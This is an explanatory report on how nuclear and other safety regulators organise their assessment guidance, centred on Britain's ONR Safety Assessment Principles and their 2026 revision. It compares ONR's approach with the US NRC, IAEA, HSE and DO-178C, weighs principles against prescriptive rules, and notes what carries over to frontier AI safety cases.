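# Safety Assessment Guidance for Safety-Critical Systems: How It Is Organised, How Assessors Use It, and What Transfers to Frontier AI

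## What safety assessment guidance is and who uses it

Safety assessment guidance is written advice for the people who decide whether a hazardous system is safe enough to build or run. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore oil platforms publish it, mostly for their own inspectors. An inspector may have to judge a very large body of engineering documents against a legal test that often comes down to a word such as "adequate". The guidance helps by setting out what a good submission contains and what an inspector can accept.

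Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls its main guidance the Safety Assessment Principles, or SAPs. ONR is now rewriting the 2014 edition. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the public consultation on the draft ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and the final version is due in December.

### The dutyholder writes and the assessor judges

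British regulators call the organisation responsible for a hazard the dutyholder. On a licensed nuclear site, this is the company that holds the licence. The dutyholder has to make a safety case, which is roughly a reasoned and documented argument that the plant is safe enough. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the dutyholder both writes and owns this document. The assessor, usually one of the regulator's inspectors, reads it and judges whether the argument succeeds.

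The reason for this arrangement is partly legal. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) places the prime responsibility for safety on whoever runs the facility, and a licensee cannot delegate it. Designers and contractors also have duties, but the licensee remains responsible for overall safety. The draft applies the same thinking to AI. If a dutyholder uses AI to generate part of a safety case, the owner should check that the material suits its purpose and tell readers where the AI had a substantial influence.

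Another, practical reason is that the dutyholder needs the safety case more than the regulator does. Directors rely on it to make decisions, and operators work within the limits it contains. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors issued in June 2026, therefore puts the dutyholder's needs first, but it also asks for a document that outsiders can review. ONR said it wanted to get safety cases back into daily use, because some had become paperwork for the regulator.

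Some checking happens before the regulator decides. Under the standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), every nuclear licensee must set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The committee advises on matters that the licence or ONR refers to it, and it can meet only if at least five members are present, including an independent one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, similarly expects operating organisations everywhere to carry out the safety assessment, arrange independent verification and then submit the result to the regulator when licensing requires it.

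*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a general pattern in which a developer produces the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. One body can be both reviewer and decision-maker, as ONR is when it assesses a nuclear safety case and then decides whether to permit the work.

Under the draft principles, the inspector selects the ones that apply, samples the safety case in proportion to the risk, and judges whether the dutyholder has shown that it meets the law. The inspector does not redesign the plant or correct the dutyholder's argument. Dutyholders also read the guidance to see how ONR will judge their work, as do reactor vendors, who can ask ONR to assess a design before anyone is licensed to build it.

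### Law, licence condition, technical standard and guidance

An assessor works with four kinds of document that newcomers easily confuse. The documents differ in who writes them and in what happens when a dutyholder does not follow them.

| Document | Who writes it | British nuclear example | If the dutyholder departs from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Parliament | Nuclear Installations Act 1965 | It commits an offence |
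| Licence condition | The regulator, using powers in the law | Licence Condition 23 | It breaches its licence, and ONR can enforce |
| Technical standard | Usually an engineering or standards body | A design code for pressure vessels | It has to justify the alternative |
| Assessment guidance | The regulator | Safety Assessment Principles | The inspector asks whether the alternative is as safe |

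Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may use a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence, and the Act's original text made a breach an offence punishable by a fine or a prison term. The Act leaves most of the detail to the licence, to which the regulator must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. A licence usually has 36 conditions, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). Most of them set a goal and let the licensee decide how to meet it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 adds a general duty to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

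Licence Condition 23 makes the safety case compulsory. The text in ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* requires the licensee to "produce an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety. The licensee must also use that case to identify the limits and conditions that keep the operation safe, which the licence calls operating rules, and must stay within them at all times. The condition does not define "adequate", or specify how many cooling pumps a reactor needs or how thick its vessel should be.

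Engineers look to technical standards for answers of that kind. A pressure vessel code, for instance, shows how to calculate the wall thickness for a given steel and pressure. The dutyholder then cites the code in its safety case. Compliance helps, but only on matters the code covers. A vessel can meet its code while the plant around it has too little emergency cooling.

The SAPs help inspectors decide what counts as adequate. ONR describes them as a framework for consistent judgements and warns that they are not sufficient as design or operating standards. The reason is fairly clear from the 2026 draft, in which the principles are a reference set from which each inspector chooses. Some that suit a power reactor may not apply to a research reactor. Inspectors should also put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with each principle. Guidance this flexible can be used to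 judge a finished argument, but it is not enough for a designer to build a plant from.

The draft's wording shows how much legal weight a passage carries. ONR writes "must" in its eight fundamental principles because they closely follow legal and international obligations. Elsewhere it mostly writes "should", and a dutyholder may propose another approach if it can show equivalent safety outcomes. More detailed guides on particular subjects sit beneath the principles, and ONR also describes these as not prescriptive.

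Mixing up these documents causes mistakes. An older ONR guide, since superseded, listed common problems with safety cases. In one, a dutyholder shows that its design meets the numerical targets in the SAPs and concludes that it has met the ALARP duty. That does not follow, because the legal duty to look for further reasonable reductions in risk applies even when a design meets the targets. An inspector who treated every "should" as an order would make the opposite mistake. ONR's power to direct a licensee to shut down a plant, for example, comes from Licence Condition 31 rather than from guidance.

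### Hazard, risk and the parts of a safety case

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how serious it would be. In a nuclear reactor, one hazard is the fission products, the radioactive atoms left behind when uranium splits. They are present in used fuel however well the operators run the plant. The risk depends on how likely they are to escape, how many people would be exposed, and what dose those people would receive.

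An engineer can reduce the hazard by keeping less radioactive material on the site. Adding another barrier reduces the risk and leaves the hazard as it was. The difference affects how inspectors spend their time: under the draft principles, they may concentrate on the hazard where it is high or where knowledge of the risk is uncertain. This seems sensible, since a low estimate of risk offers little comfort if nobody can defend the estimate. (ONR also uses "hazard" for events that threaten a plant, such as floods and fires, so both senses turn up in nuclear documents.)

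ONR defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. The licence defines it as the document or documents that the licensee produces under Licence Condition 14. People in the industry use the term for both the reasoning and the files that contain it. Buhl and colleagues define it for any industry as an argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The context matters because a case for running a reactor at full power does not cover dismantling it. They put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. On their definition, neither a set of test results nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case, because someone still has to explain why the results or practices mean the system is safe enough.

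ONR expects a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. Its example of a claim is that reactor fuel stays intact during normal operation and foreseeable faults, such as the loss of a pump, and so contains the fission products. In most power reactors, the fuel consists of uranium dioxide pellets sealed inside metal tubes, which keep the fission products in.

A claim is an assertion that the dutyholder must be able to show is true, with suitable confidence. This one is too broad to check in a single step, so the author of a safety case would break it into smaller claims. A simplified version might have three:

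- The tubes leave the factory without leaks.
- Corrosion and wear do not make a hole in a tube during its time in the reactor.
- The metal stays cool enough to keep its strength, both in normal running and in every fault on the list.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these smaller claims to the main claim. Here it would be that a tube can fail only through a manufacturing defect, slow damage or overheating, and that the dutyholder has ruled out each of them. But pellets can also swell during a fast rise in power and crack the tube from the inside. If the argument leaves out that mechanism, all three smaller claims can be true and the main claim still false.

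Evidence consists of the facts that support the claims and arguments. For the fuel, it could include temperature calculations, reports that check the computer code against experiments, and records of leaking fuel from other reactors. ONR said in its older guide that evidence has no value until someone links it to a claim. For example, ten thousand temperature readings prove little until someone explains which claim they support and why that many readings is enough.

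Some engineers use "argument" for the whole chain of smaller claims, and others use it only for the justification of each link. Many draw the structure as a diagram. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the Goal Structuring Notation as the most common way to do this. ONR has no preference about which method a dutyholder uses, and tells its inspectors not to insist on one.

The claim about the fuel has to be turned into a rule that operators can follow. Analysts may find that a tube is in danger once the heat flowing through its surface passes a critical value, because steam then blankets the metal and cooling falls sharply. Operators cannot readily measure that value, so ONR advises licensees to write the operating rule, where possible, in terms of pressures and temperatures that operators can read. Operators then have to follow the rule, and the draft principles include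 a reminder that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe.

### How safety cases spread

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. However, Britain had licensed reactors since the early 1960s, and the explicit duty to produce a safety case is in the licence conditions. It is probably best to treat 1965 as the date of the legal framework and assume that the modern form of the document came later.

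In other industries, companies had mostly shown safety by following fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine their systems' safety comprehensively. The offshore oil industry changed its approach after explosions and fire killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations made this compulsory from 1993. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced that first set, and newer regulations have covered most British offshore waters since 2015.

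Britain's railways adopted safety cases in 1994, during privatisation. Five years later two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. Cullen also led the inquiry into that accident. He thought a safety case regime should make people "think as actively as they can" about reducing risks, and ONR still quotes that remark to its inspectors. The railways moved to safety certificates in 2006.

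The Ministry of Defence adopted safety cases for military equipment in the 1990s. A Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 servicemen aboard, and an independent review in 2009 severely criticised the quality of that safety case. The method nevertheless kept spreading, and Feakins and colleagues list cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among its later uses.

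The use of safety cases has recently spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests such models, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing risks from their models. Feakins and colleagues welcome the interest but argue that the AI versions have departed from the original method. Many concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas in older industries the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired.

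## How the guidance documents are organised

ONR's safety guidance has three layers, the first two of which are in the SAPs. The top layer consists of eight fundamental principles, which use the word "must". The second consists of principles on subjects such as siting, fault analysis and decommissioning, which use "should". The third consists of technical assessment guides (TAGs), each of which gives detailed advice on one subject.

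Each lower layer of guidance is easier to check against a real plant, but less binding. The fundamental principle on accidents is close to a legal duty, but it would not help an inspector decide how many canisters of plutonium may be kept in one glovebox (a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall). One of the technical guides has an example on that question, but licensees don't have to follow it.

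### The three layers

ONR drew its eight fundamental principles from the IAEA's ten. The table summarises the eight from ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026). The matching IAEA numbers come from ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), a guide to the same eight principles in the 2014 edition.

| Code | What it requires | IAEA principle |
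| --- | --- | --- |
| FP.1 | Whoever runs the facility has the prime responsibility for safety | 1 |
| FP.2 | Organisations establish and sustain effective leadership and management for safety | 3 |
| FP.3 | Protection provides the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable | 5 |
| FP.4 | Dutyholders show that they understand and control the hazards | 5 |
| FP.5 | No individual bears an unacceptable risk of harm | 6 |
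| FP.6 | Dutyholders take all reasonably practicable steps to prevent and mitigate accidents | 8 |
| FP.7 | Emergency arrangements are in place | 9 |
| FP.8 | People now and in the future have adequate protection from radiation | 7 |

Three IAEA principles have no counterpart in the SAPs. They concern the legal framework that governments provide, whether a facility's benefits justify its risks, and radiation from unregulated sources. An inspector cannot settle any of these by reading a safety case, so it makes sense that the SAPs leave them out.

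Inspectors do not normally need to test a fundamental principle directly, because ONR considers it enough for the installation to meet all the applicable subject principles. For the accident-prevention part of FP.6, for instance, the inspector would check that the plant is robust, judged against the technical principles, and that it is operated safely under good management and the site licence. Most of the assessment therefore happens in the middle layer.

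The draft has sixteen chapters of subject principles. The engineering and design chapter is about 33 pages long, while the land quality chapter is only two. ONR uses "should" in the subject principles because British health and safety law mostly requires what is reasonably practicable, which depends on the scale of the hazard and the risk. A few subject principles repeat statutory requirements, and these use stronger wording than "should".

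There are far more guides than chapters. An older list, ONR's *Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs)*, has 75 entries, one of them already replaced. Their subjects range from radiation shielding and graphite reactor cores to staffing levels and property transactions on licensed sites. Inspectors use the guides at their discretion, according to ONR's *Technical assessment guides (TAGs)*. ONR also publishes technical inspection guides, which help inspectors check on site that a licensee's arrangements work.

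### Inside a principle and inside a guide

Each principle has a code, a title, a short statement and some explanation. KP.4, for example, is the fourth of the "key principles" and is titled "Defence in depth". Its statement is that there should be "multiple independent barriers to fault progression", and the explanation runs to several paragraphs and a table. In the 2014 edition, ONR printed each statement in a box and numbered the paragraphs around it so that an inspector could cite either.

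An inspector who copied only the statements into a checklist could miss exceptions given in the explanations. For example, KP.3 calls for a demonstration that accident sequences leading to a large or early release of radioactive material are "practically eliminated". Under the explanation, a dutyholder can do this by showing that the sequence is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. ONR also accepts in the explanation that the full demonstration may be disproportionate for some facilities.

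The guides follow a template of five numbered parts, with appendices and a document-control page at the end. The right-hand column below shows how the template is applied in ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide to assessing the limits operators must stay within.

| Part | Purpose | In the operating rules guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Introduction | Places the guide within ONR's wider set | Standard text |
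| 2. Purpose and scope | Defines the subject and its boundaries | How licensees derive operating rules; a separate inspection guide covers compliance |
| 3. Relationship to the licence and the law | Links the advice to legal duties | Licence Conditions 23 (operating rules), 24 (operating instructions) and 27 (safety devices) |
| 4. Relationship to the SAPs and international standards | Links the advice to principles | SC.6 on safety case content, EKP.3 on defence in depth, and European and IAEA standards |
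| 5. Advice to inspectors | Gives the substance | Types of rule, where they come from, and what makes a rule usable |
| Appendices | Add checklists and examples | Sixteen tests of a sound rule, common misconceptions, a plutonium example |
| Document control | Records the version | Issue 7.1, May 2026; next review May 2031 |

ONR's *Civil engineering* has the same five parts, although buildings and operating rules have little in common. In both guides, the advice starts several pages in. The earlier pages must be tedious for an experienced inspector, but they let anyone trace advice back to a licence condition or an international standard, which is useful when a dutyholder asks why ONR wants something.

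The advice is often concrete. In the operating rules guide, ONR distinguishes a rule, such as the maximum number of cans in a glovebox, from an instruction, such as the procedure for moving a can in or out. ONR also explains that Licence Condition 23 covers every limit that the safety case relies on, whatever the licensee calls it, correcting a common belief that it covers only limits formally labelled "operating rules".

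### Following defence in depth through the layers

Defence in depth means having several independent barriers, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. The idea appears in every layer of the guidance, which makes it a good way to see how the layers fit together.

The starting point is the eighth of the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), which calls for all practical efforts to prevent and mitigate accidents. The supporting text, reproduced in lecture slides from ICTP, an international physics centre in Trieste, states that no single technical, human or organisational failure should be able to cause harm, and that harmful combinations of failures should be very improbable. Each level of defence must also be effective independently of the others. The IAEA counts strong management and a suitable site, as well as equipment, among the means of defence.

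ONR's FP.6 is almost the same sentence, but it replaces "practical efforts" with "reasonably practicable steps", which brings in the British legal test. The explanation beneath it names defence in depth and refers the inspector to KP.4, where ONR sets out five levels taken from the IAEA's design requirements for nuclear power plants.

| Level | Aim | Typical means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, good construction and maintenance, safety margins |
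| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and stop it getting worse | Control systems, alarms, operating procedures |
| 3 | Control the faults that the plant is designed to withstand | Safety systems, multiple barriers, fault procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond those faults | Accident management measures |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a significant release | On-site and off-site emergency response |

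The levels should be independent of each other where possible. If an alarm and an automatic shutdown system share a power supply, for example, losing it weakens both levels 2 and 3. ONR also wants reliable barriers early in the sequence, so that later ones are needed less often. Its 2023 guide adds that dutyholders should not use mitigation to justify weaker protection earlier on. For example, a good evacuation plan would not justify a poor cooling system.

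The guide on operating rules turns the levels into limits, which give an inspector something to measure. ONR suggests a set of rules under which a plant cannot move from one level to the next without breaking at least one.

ONR's example is the plutonium glovebox. Too much plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose the licensee's analysis shows that four canisters in the glovebox are safe, but cannot show this for five. ONR would then expect three limits:

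- In normal operation, the glovebox holds no more than one canister, assuming the work does not need more. This limit belongs to level 2.
- Safety measures prevent more than two canisters from being present, to protect against foreseeable faults. This is the level 3 limit.
- The safety limit, at level 4, is four canisters.

Someone who brings in a second canister by mistake therefore breaks the one-canister rule while the glovebox is still two canisters short of the safety limit. ONR would typically give this rule and the measures against extra canisters the highest grade of importance. The safety limit can have a lower grade, because the glovebox would approach it only in extreme conditions. If the analysis supports no more than two canisters, the level 3 limit and the safety limit are both two, and the safety case has to show that enough defence in depth remains.

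Many of the limits for reactors concern equipment. In ONR's example, a station might normally need all four of its emergency feed pumps to be available. It may run with three for perhaps 24 hours during planned maintenance, and with two for a shorter period, before it has to shut down. Other conditions may apply in the meantime, such as a cap on the reactor's power.

Some levels may not need rules of their own. At level 1, the designers should already have dealt with most of the limits. At some facilities, a fault would go from level 3 to level 5 too quickly for operators to act in between. Many rules come from design basis analysis, a conservative study of the faults that a plant must withstand, but ONR accepts this method as demonstrating only some of the levels.

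### The 2026 revision

ONR (2025) announced the review of the SAPs in September 2025 and planned to publish the result in summer 2026. Its specialists first evaluated the principles in their own fields, and ONR then used AI, with human oversight, to help with the drafting. ONR consulted on the draft in the summer but had not published the final version by 5 December, so the 2014 edition, with minor revisions from January 2020, was still current and the draft's wording could still change.

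The 2014 edition followed the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. ONR's chief inspector had reported no significant gaps in the principles, but recommended a review to make sure they reflected the lessons of the accident. The 2026 revision owes more to complaints about complexity. A taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister had called for a "fundamental reset" of how the industry develops safety cases. In the consultation document, ONR (2026) says the revision is meant to bring the principles into line with current law and international standards, and to make them shorter and clearer.

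The draft is about 40 per cent shorter than the 2014 edition, at roughly 114 pages against 194, excluding annexes, glossary and other back matter. The full page counts, 118 against 225, exaggerate the cut a little because the 2014 edition has about 30 pages of back matter.

Much of the saving comes from merging principles. The 2014 edition had 26 headings under engineering alone, with separate ones for pressure systems, metal structures and non-metal structures. For structural integrity, ONR's draft combines the expectations on examination, redundancy, diversity and qualification in a single principle. It also drops the expectations for specific hazards. Inspectors will instead apply one sequence to all hazards, in which the dutyholder identifies them, screens out the unimportant ones, and characterises and analyses the rest. The draft also changes "computer-based safety systems" to "programmable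 safety systems", because some modern systems depend on programmable logic chips rather than ordinary computers.

Graphite is a good test of whether merging principles loses anything. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors use graphite blocks to slow down neutrons, and the blocks crack and lose mass with age. The 2014 edition has about five pages of principles on graphite cores. The draft has none specific to graphite, because ONR wants principles that suit any technology. Inspectors would apply general principles about materials instead, and an inspector assessing an ageing reactor would probably rely more on the separate technical guide to graphite cores. If so, part of the simplification comes from moving detail out of the principles and into the technical guides, which become more important.

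The draft also makes small changes to the fundamental principles. The wording of FP.4 changes from "a comprehensive and systematic approach to safety assessment" to a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, a phrase that British regulations already use for workplace risk assessments. ONR has also renamed and revised some of its numerical risk levels. It intends to update that part again once a government panel reports on what level of nuclear risk is tolerable, and it has not ruled out another revision of the whole document after 2026.

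ONR had already simplified its guidance on safety cases by then. In June 2026 it replaced two guides, TAG-051 on the purpose, scope and content of safety cases and TAG-050 on periodic safety reviews, with a single guide, TAG-001. In a periodic safety review, a licensee re-examines its safety case and its plant, typically every ten years. ONR said the older guides contained unnecessary complexity, duplication and detail. According to the revision notes in TAG-001, ONR did not fundamentally change the standards it expects, apart from adding some initial guidance on the use of AI.

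The revision creates a practical problem with numbering. In 2014 ONR kept the codes from the 2006 edition for continuity, but the draft changes many of them. Defence in depth, for example, moves from EKP.3 to KP.4. TAG-001 cites SC.8 for ownership of the safety case, but in the draft ownership is SC.2 and SC.8 concerns maintenance. If ONR adopts the draft unchanged, inspectors who follow that reference will find the wrong principle until ONR updates TAG-001, which is only a few months old.

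### Four other designs

ONR arranges its guidance mainly by engineering subject and lets inspectors choose what applies. Other regulators and standards bodies have organised theirs quite differently.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) builds its *Standard Review Plan* around the reviewer's job. The plan follows the chapters of the safety analysis report that an applicant submits, so a reviewer can open the matching section and work through it. The section on loss-of-coolant accidents, in its 2007 revision, shows the four main parts:

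- **Areas of review** define what the reviewer examines, in this case the applicant's analysis of pipe breaks of various sizes and in various places.
- **Acceptance criteria** list the regulations that apply and acceptable ways of meeting them. One criterion is that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C.
- **Review procedures** give the steps to take, such as checking that the applicant has analysed enough breaks to find the worst one.
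- **Evaluation findings** provide model wording for the conclusions that the reviewer should be able to support.

The NRC publishes those conclusions in a safety evaluation report. The SAPs contain no model findings of this kind, and ONR covers how to conduct an assessment in a separate guide, *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022). Applicants do not have to comply with the NRC's plan, but the NRC's regulations require them to identify where they depart from the plan's acceptance criteria and explain how their alternative still meets the regulations.

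The IAEA writes for governments and operators as well as regulators. ONR describes the IAEA's safety standards as a hierarchy of three tiers. Safety Fundamentals contain the basic objective and principles, Safety Requirements use "shall", and Safety Guides use "should". Defence in depth, for example, is a principle in the top tier, a numbered requirement in the middle tier, and the subject of recommendations in the guides. The standards bind the IAEA in its own work and states in projects it assists, but otherwise each country decides whether to adopt them. ONR's system has no close equivalent of the middle tier, because Britain puts its compulsory requirements in legislation and site licences.

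*Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases*, written by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is organised mainly around what the law requires a safety case to demonstrate. Among other things, operators must show that they have identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and arranged measures to control them. HSE gives its specialists further guidance on particular topics, much as ONR does with its TAGs. An operator cannot run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

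DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, looks more like a checklist. RTCA, an American standards body, developed it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and published it in 2011. An annex contains ten tables in which each row is an objective for the developer to meet. The columns show which software the objective applies to, whether someone independent has to check it, and which document should contain the evidence.

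The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic accident, has 71 objectives. Level D, where the effect would be minor, has 26, and level E has none. One objective that applies only at level A requires tests showing that each condition in a software decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys a device when the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning, the tests have to show that changing either condition alone can change whether the device deploys.

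Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as one way to comply with their rules. A developer can propose a different one in the plan it submits at the start, and at the end it summarises its compliance in a software accomplishment summary. So developers and certifiers use the same tables, whereas ONR wrote the SAPs mainly for its inspectors.

| Guidance | Intended reader | Unit of guidance | Legal force | Treatment of alternatives | How judgement is recorded |
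| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ONR's SAPs and TAGs | ONR inspectors; dutyholders also read them | A principle with an explanation, and a guide for each subject | Guidance, although the "must" principles closely follow legal duties | The dutyholder shows an equivalent safety outcome | The inspector's assessment report, with no model findings in the SAPs |
| NRC's *Standard Review Plan* | NRC reviewers; applicants also use it | A review section with four main parts | Guidance that cites binding regulations | The applicant identifies each difference and shows that it meets the regulations | A safety evaluation report that draws on model findings |
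| IAEA safety standards | Governments, regulators and operators | A principle, a "shall" requirement or a "should" recommendation | Binding on the IAEA's own work and projects it assists; otherwise each state decides | Equivalent measures can replace a guide's recommendations | Each national regulator uses its own form |
| HSE's offshore principles | HSE assessors; operators also read them | A principle tied to something the case must demonstrate | Guidance on a case that the law requires | The operator justifies another way of making the demonstration | A formal decision on whether to accept the case |
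| DO-178C | Software developers and certifiers | An objective in a table, graded by software level | One accepted means of complying with aviation rules | The developer proposes another method and the regulator has to agree | The developer's accomplishment summary and the regulator's approval |

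## Choosing between principles and prescriptive rules

The regulators described so far differ in how much they fix in advance. ONR mostly states the outcome it wants and leaves the method to the dutyholder. A prescriptive rule instead specifies the method, the design feature or the numerical limit. Anyone who writes assessment guidance must choose between these approaches for each requirement, and the choice affects what designers can build, how long an assessment takes and how much the assessor needs to know.

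*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on regulating frontier AI, treats principles and prescriptive rules as ends of a spectrum. At the principles end, a regulator could require AI systems to be safe and secure. At the rules end, it could require developers to train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. The best point on the spectrum can differ between requirements and change over time.

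### One reactor fault under both styles

In a water-cooled reactor, a broken pipe can cause a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency systems have to get water into the core quickly. The metal tubes around the fuel (cladding) are usually a zirconium alloy. When they get very hot, they react with steam, which makes them brittle and produces hydrogen and more heat. Brittle tubes can shatter when cold water reaches them, and water may not be able to cool the debris.

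American law sets five criteria for this accident, in section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations. The current text is in the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. As of 17 July 2026, the licensee's calculations had to show that:

- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C);
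- oxidation nowhere exceeds 17 per cent of the cladding's original thickness;
- the hydrogen produced is no more than 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core keeps a shape that water can cool;
- the core stays acceptably cool for as long as its radioactivity requires.

Only the first three of this section's five criteria are numerical, although people often cite it as a model of prescription. The last two describe outcomes, and an assessor has to judge whether a damaged core would still be "amenable to cooling".

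The NRC also regulates the calculation. The licensee must analyse a range of pipe breaks, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. It can use a realistic computer model, but must then estimate the uncertainties and show a high probability of staying within the limits. Alternatively, it can use a model with features that the NRC specifies in an appendix.

The rules even cover errors in the analysis. Suppose a licensee calculates a peak temperature of 2,100°F and then finds an error that adds 60°F. The plant still complies, but because the change exceeds 50°F, the licensee has to tell the NRC within 30 days and usually propose a schedule for redoing the analysis. Two errors of 30°F in opposite directions also trigger the report, because the NRC adds the sizes of the changes regardless of direction. This seems wise, since a model can be poor even if its errors happen to cancel.

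The SAPs give British inspectors no equivalent list of numbers. Under the 2014 edition, a plant should have enough coolant and flow to stay within its safety limits during the faults it must withstand. ONR's guide to operating rules cites other engineering principles on maintaining essential safety functions and identifying the minimum equipment that must be available. The dutyholder proposes and justifies the safety limits. It could use the American figure of 2,200°F, but it would have to show that this suits its own fuel and still consider whether any further improvement was reasonably practicable.

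| | American rule | British principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the regulator fixes | Three numerical limits, two outcomes and the requirements for an acceptable model | The safety outcome and the qualities of a good analysis |
| What the designer can change | Pumps, tanks, pipework and layout | The same, plus the cladding material and the limits, with justification |
| What the assessor checks | Whether the model is acceptable, the analysis includes the worst break and the results meet the criteria | The same kind of analysis, plus whether the limits are the right ones and whether more could reasonably be done |
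| What settles the matter | Meeting the criteria | A judgement that the case is adequate and the risk is ALARP |

New materials show the difference most clearly. The American section covers uranium oxide fuel in cladding made of zircaloy or ZIRLO, both zirconium alloys. A company with a better alloy needs an exemption or a rule change, however good its experiments are. In Britain, the company could include those experiments in its safety case straight away, but ONR would need an inspector able to judge them.

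### What each style does well

The best argument for rules is that everyone knows the target before they spend any money. A designer can size the emergency pumps to keep the fuel cladding below 2,200°F without guessing what an inspector will want. Two reviewers with the same calculation should reach the same answer, and an outsider can see whether the plant passed. A junior reviewer can also stand firm against a large company by pointing to the limit, whereas under a principle the reviewer may have to win a technical argument against people who know the plant much better.

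Schuett and colleagues likewise say that rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce. The saving can be smaller than it looks, because deciding whether to believe a figure of 2,150 takes a great deal of skill, even if comparing it with a limit of 2,200 takes none. Rules are cheapest to check when they cover things an inspector can count or see, such as how many pumps are available.

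But whoever writes a prescriptive rule has to know the right answer in advance and keep it up to date. The cladding limits date from 1974. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis evolution* (2026), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, traces their origin and concludes that the temperature and oxidation limits were surrogates for keeping the core in a coolable shape. A surrogate works only while it remains linked to the real goal. Researchers later found new ways for cladding to become brittle in this kind of accident, and NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed replacing the old criteria.

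Two years later, the NRC's staff had the replacement ready and asked the commissioners to approve it in *Draft Final Rule* (McCree, 2016). More than ten years after that, the regulation still contained the 1974 limits and had last been amended in 2007. The American industry now wants to leave fuel in reactors for longer, which raises the concern that fuel pellets will break up in an accident and escape through burst cladding. Cladding temperature, which the regulation limits, does not measure that risk directly.

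A prescriptive rule gives people something definite to dispute. Members of the public have also asked the NRC to change its numbers, in opposite directions. A 2009 petition, examined in NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*, argued that the 2,200°F limit was not cautious enough. Another, described in the Federal Register, cited German practice and asked the agency to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1 per cent for small breaks and 10 per cent for large ones.

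Principles avoid much of this problem because the dutyholder can respond to new evidence without waiting for the regulator to change the rules. They also make it harder to comply without understanding. A company that must set its own cladding limit needs to know how its cladding fails, while one that gets the limit from the regulator can comply knowing only the number. Schuett and colleagues warn that rules can encourage this kind of box-ticking attitude.

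Christopher Decker's *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches*, a 2018 research paper for the British government, says the choice between principles and prescriptive rules depends on the setting. A fixed numerical limit can prevent a lot of repeated argument about cladding, I-beams or electrical wiring, where many companies do similar things and the failure modes are well known. It is less suitable where the technology changes faster than the regulator can amend the limit.

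### How principles turn into rules

A regulator that chooses principles may still end up with rules, because companies that are unsure what it will accept may all take the same cautious approach instead of using the flexibility that principles are meant to give them. Julia Black, a scholar of financial regulation, described this problem in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008).

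British safety regulation does this mainly through relevant good practice, meaning the established controls and standards that an assessor uses as a benchmark for what is reasonably practicable. If most operators already fit a certain alarm, a company that leaves it out should explain why, and nobody needs to work out the costs and benefits of alarms from scratch. Companies with lower hazards can use good practice to show that they have met the ALARP duty without writing a detailed safety case.

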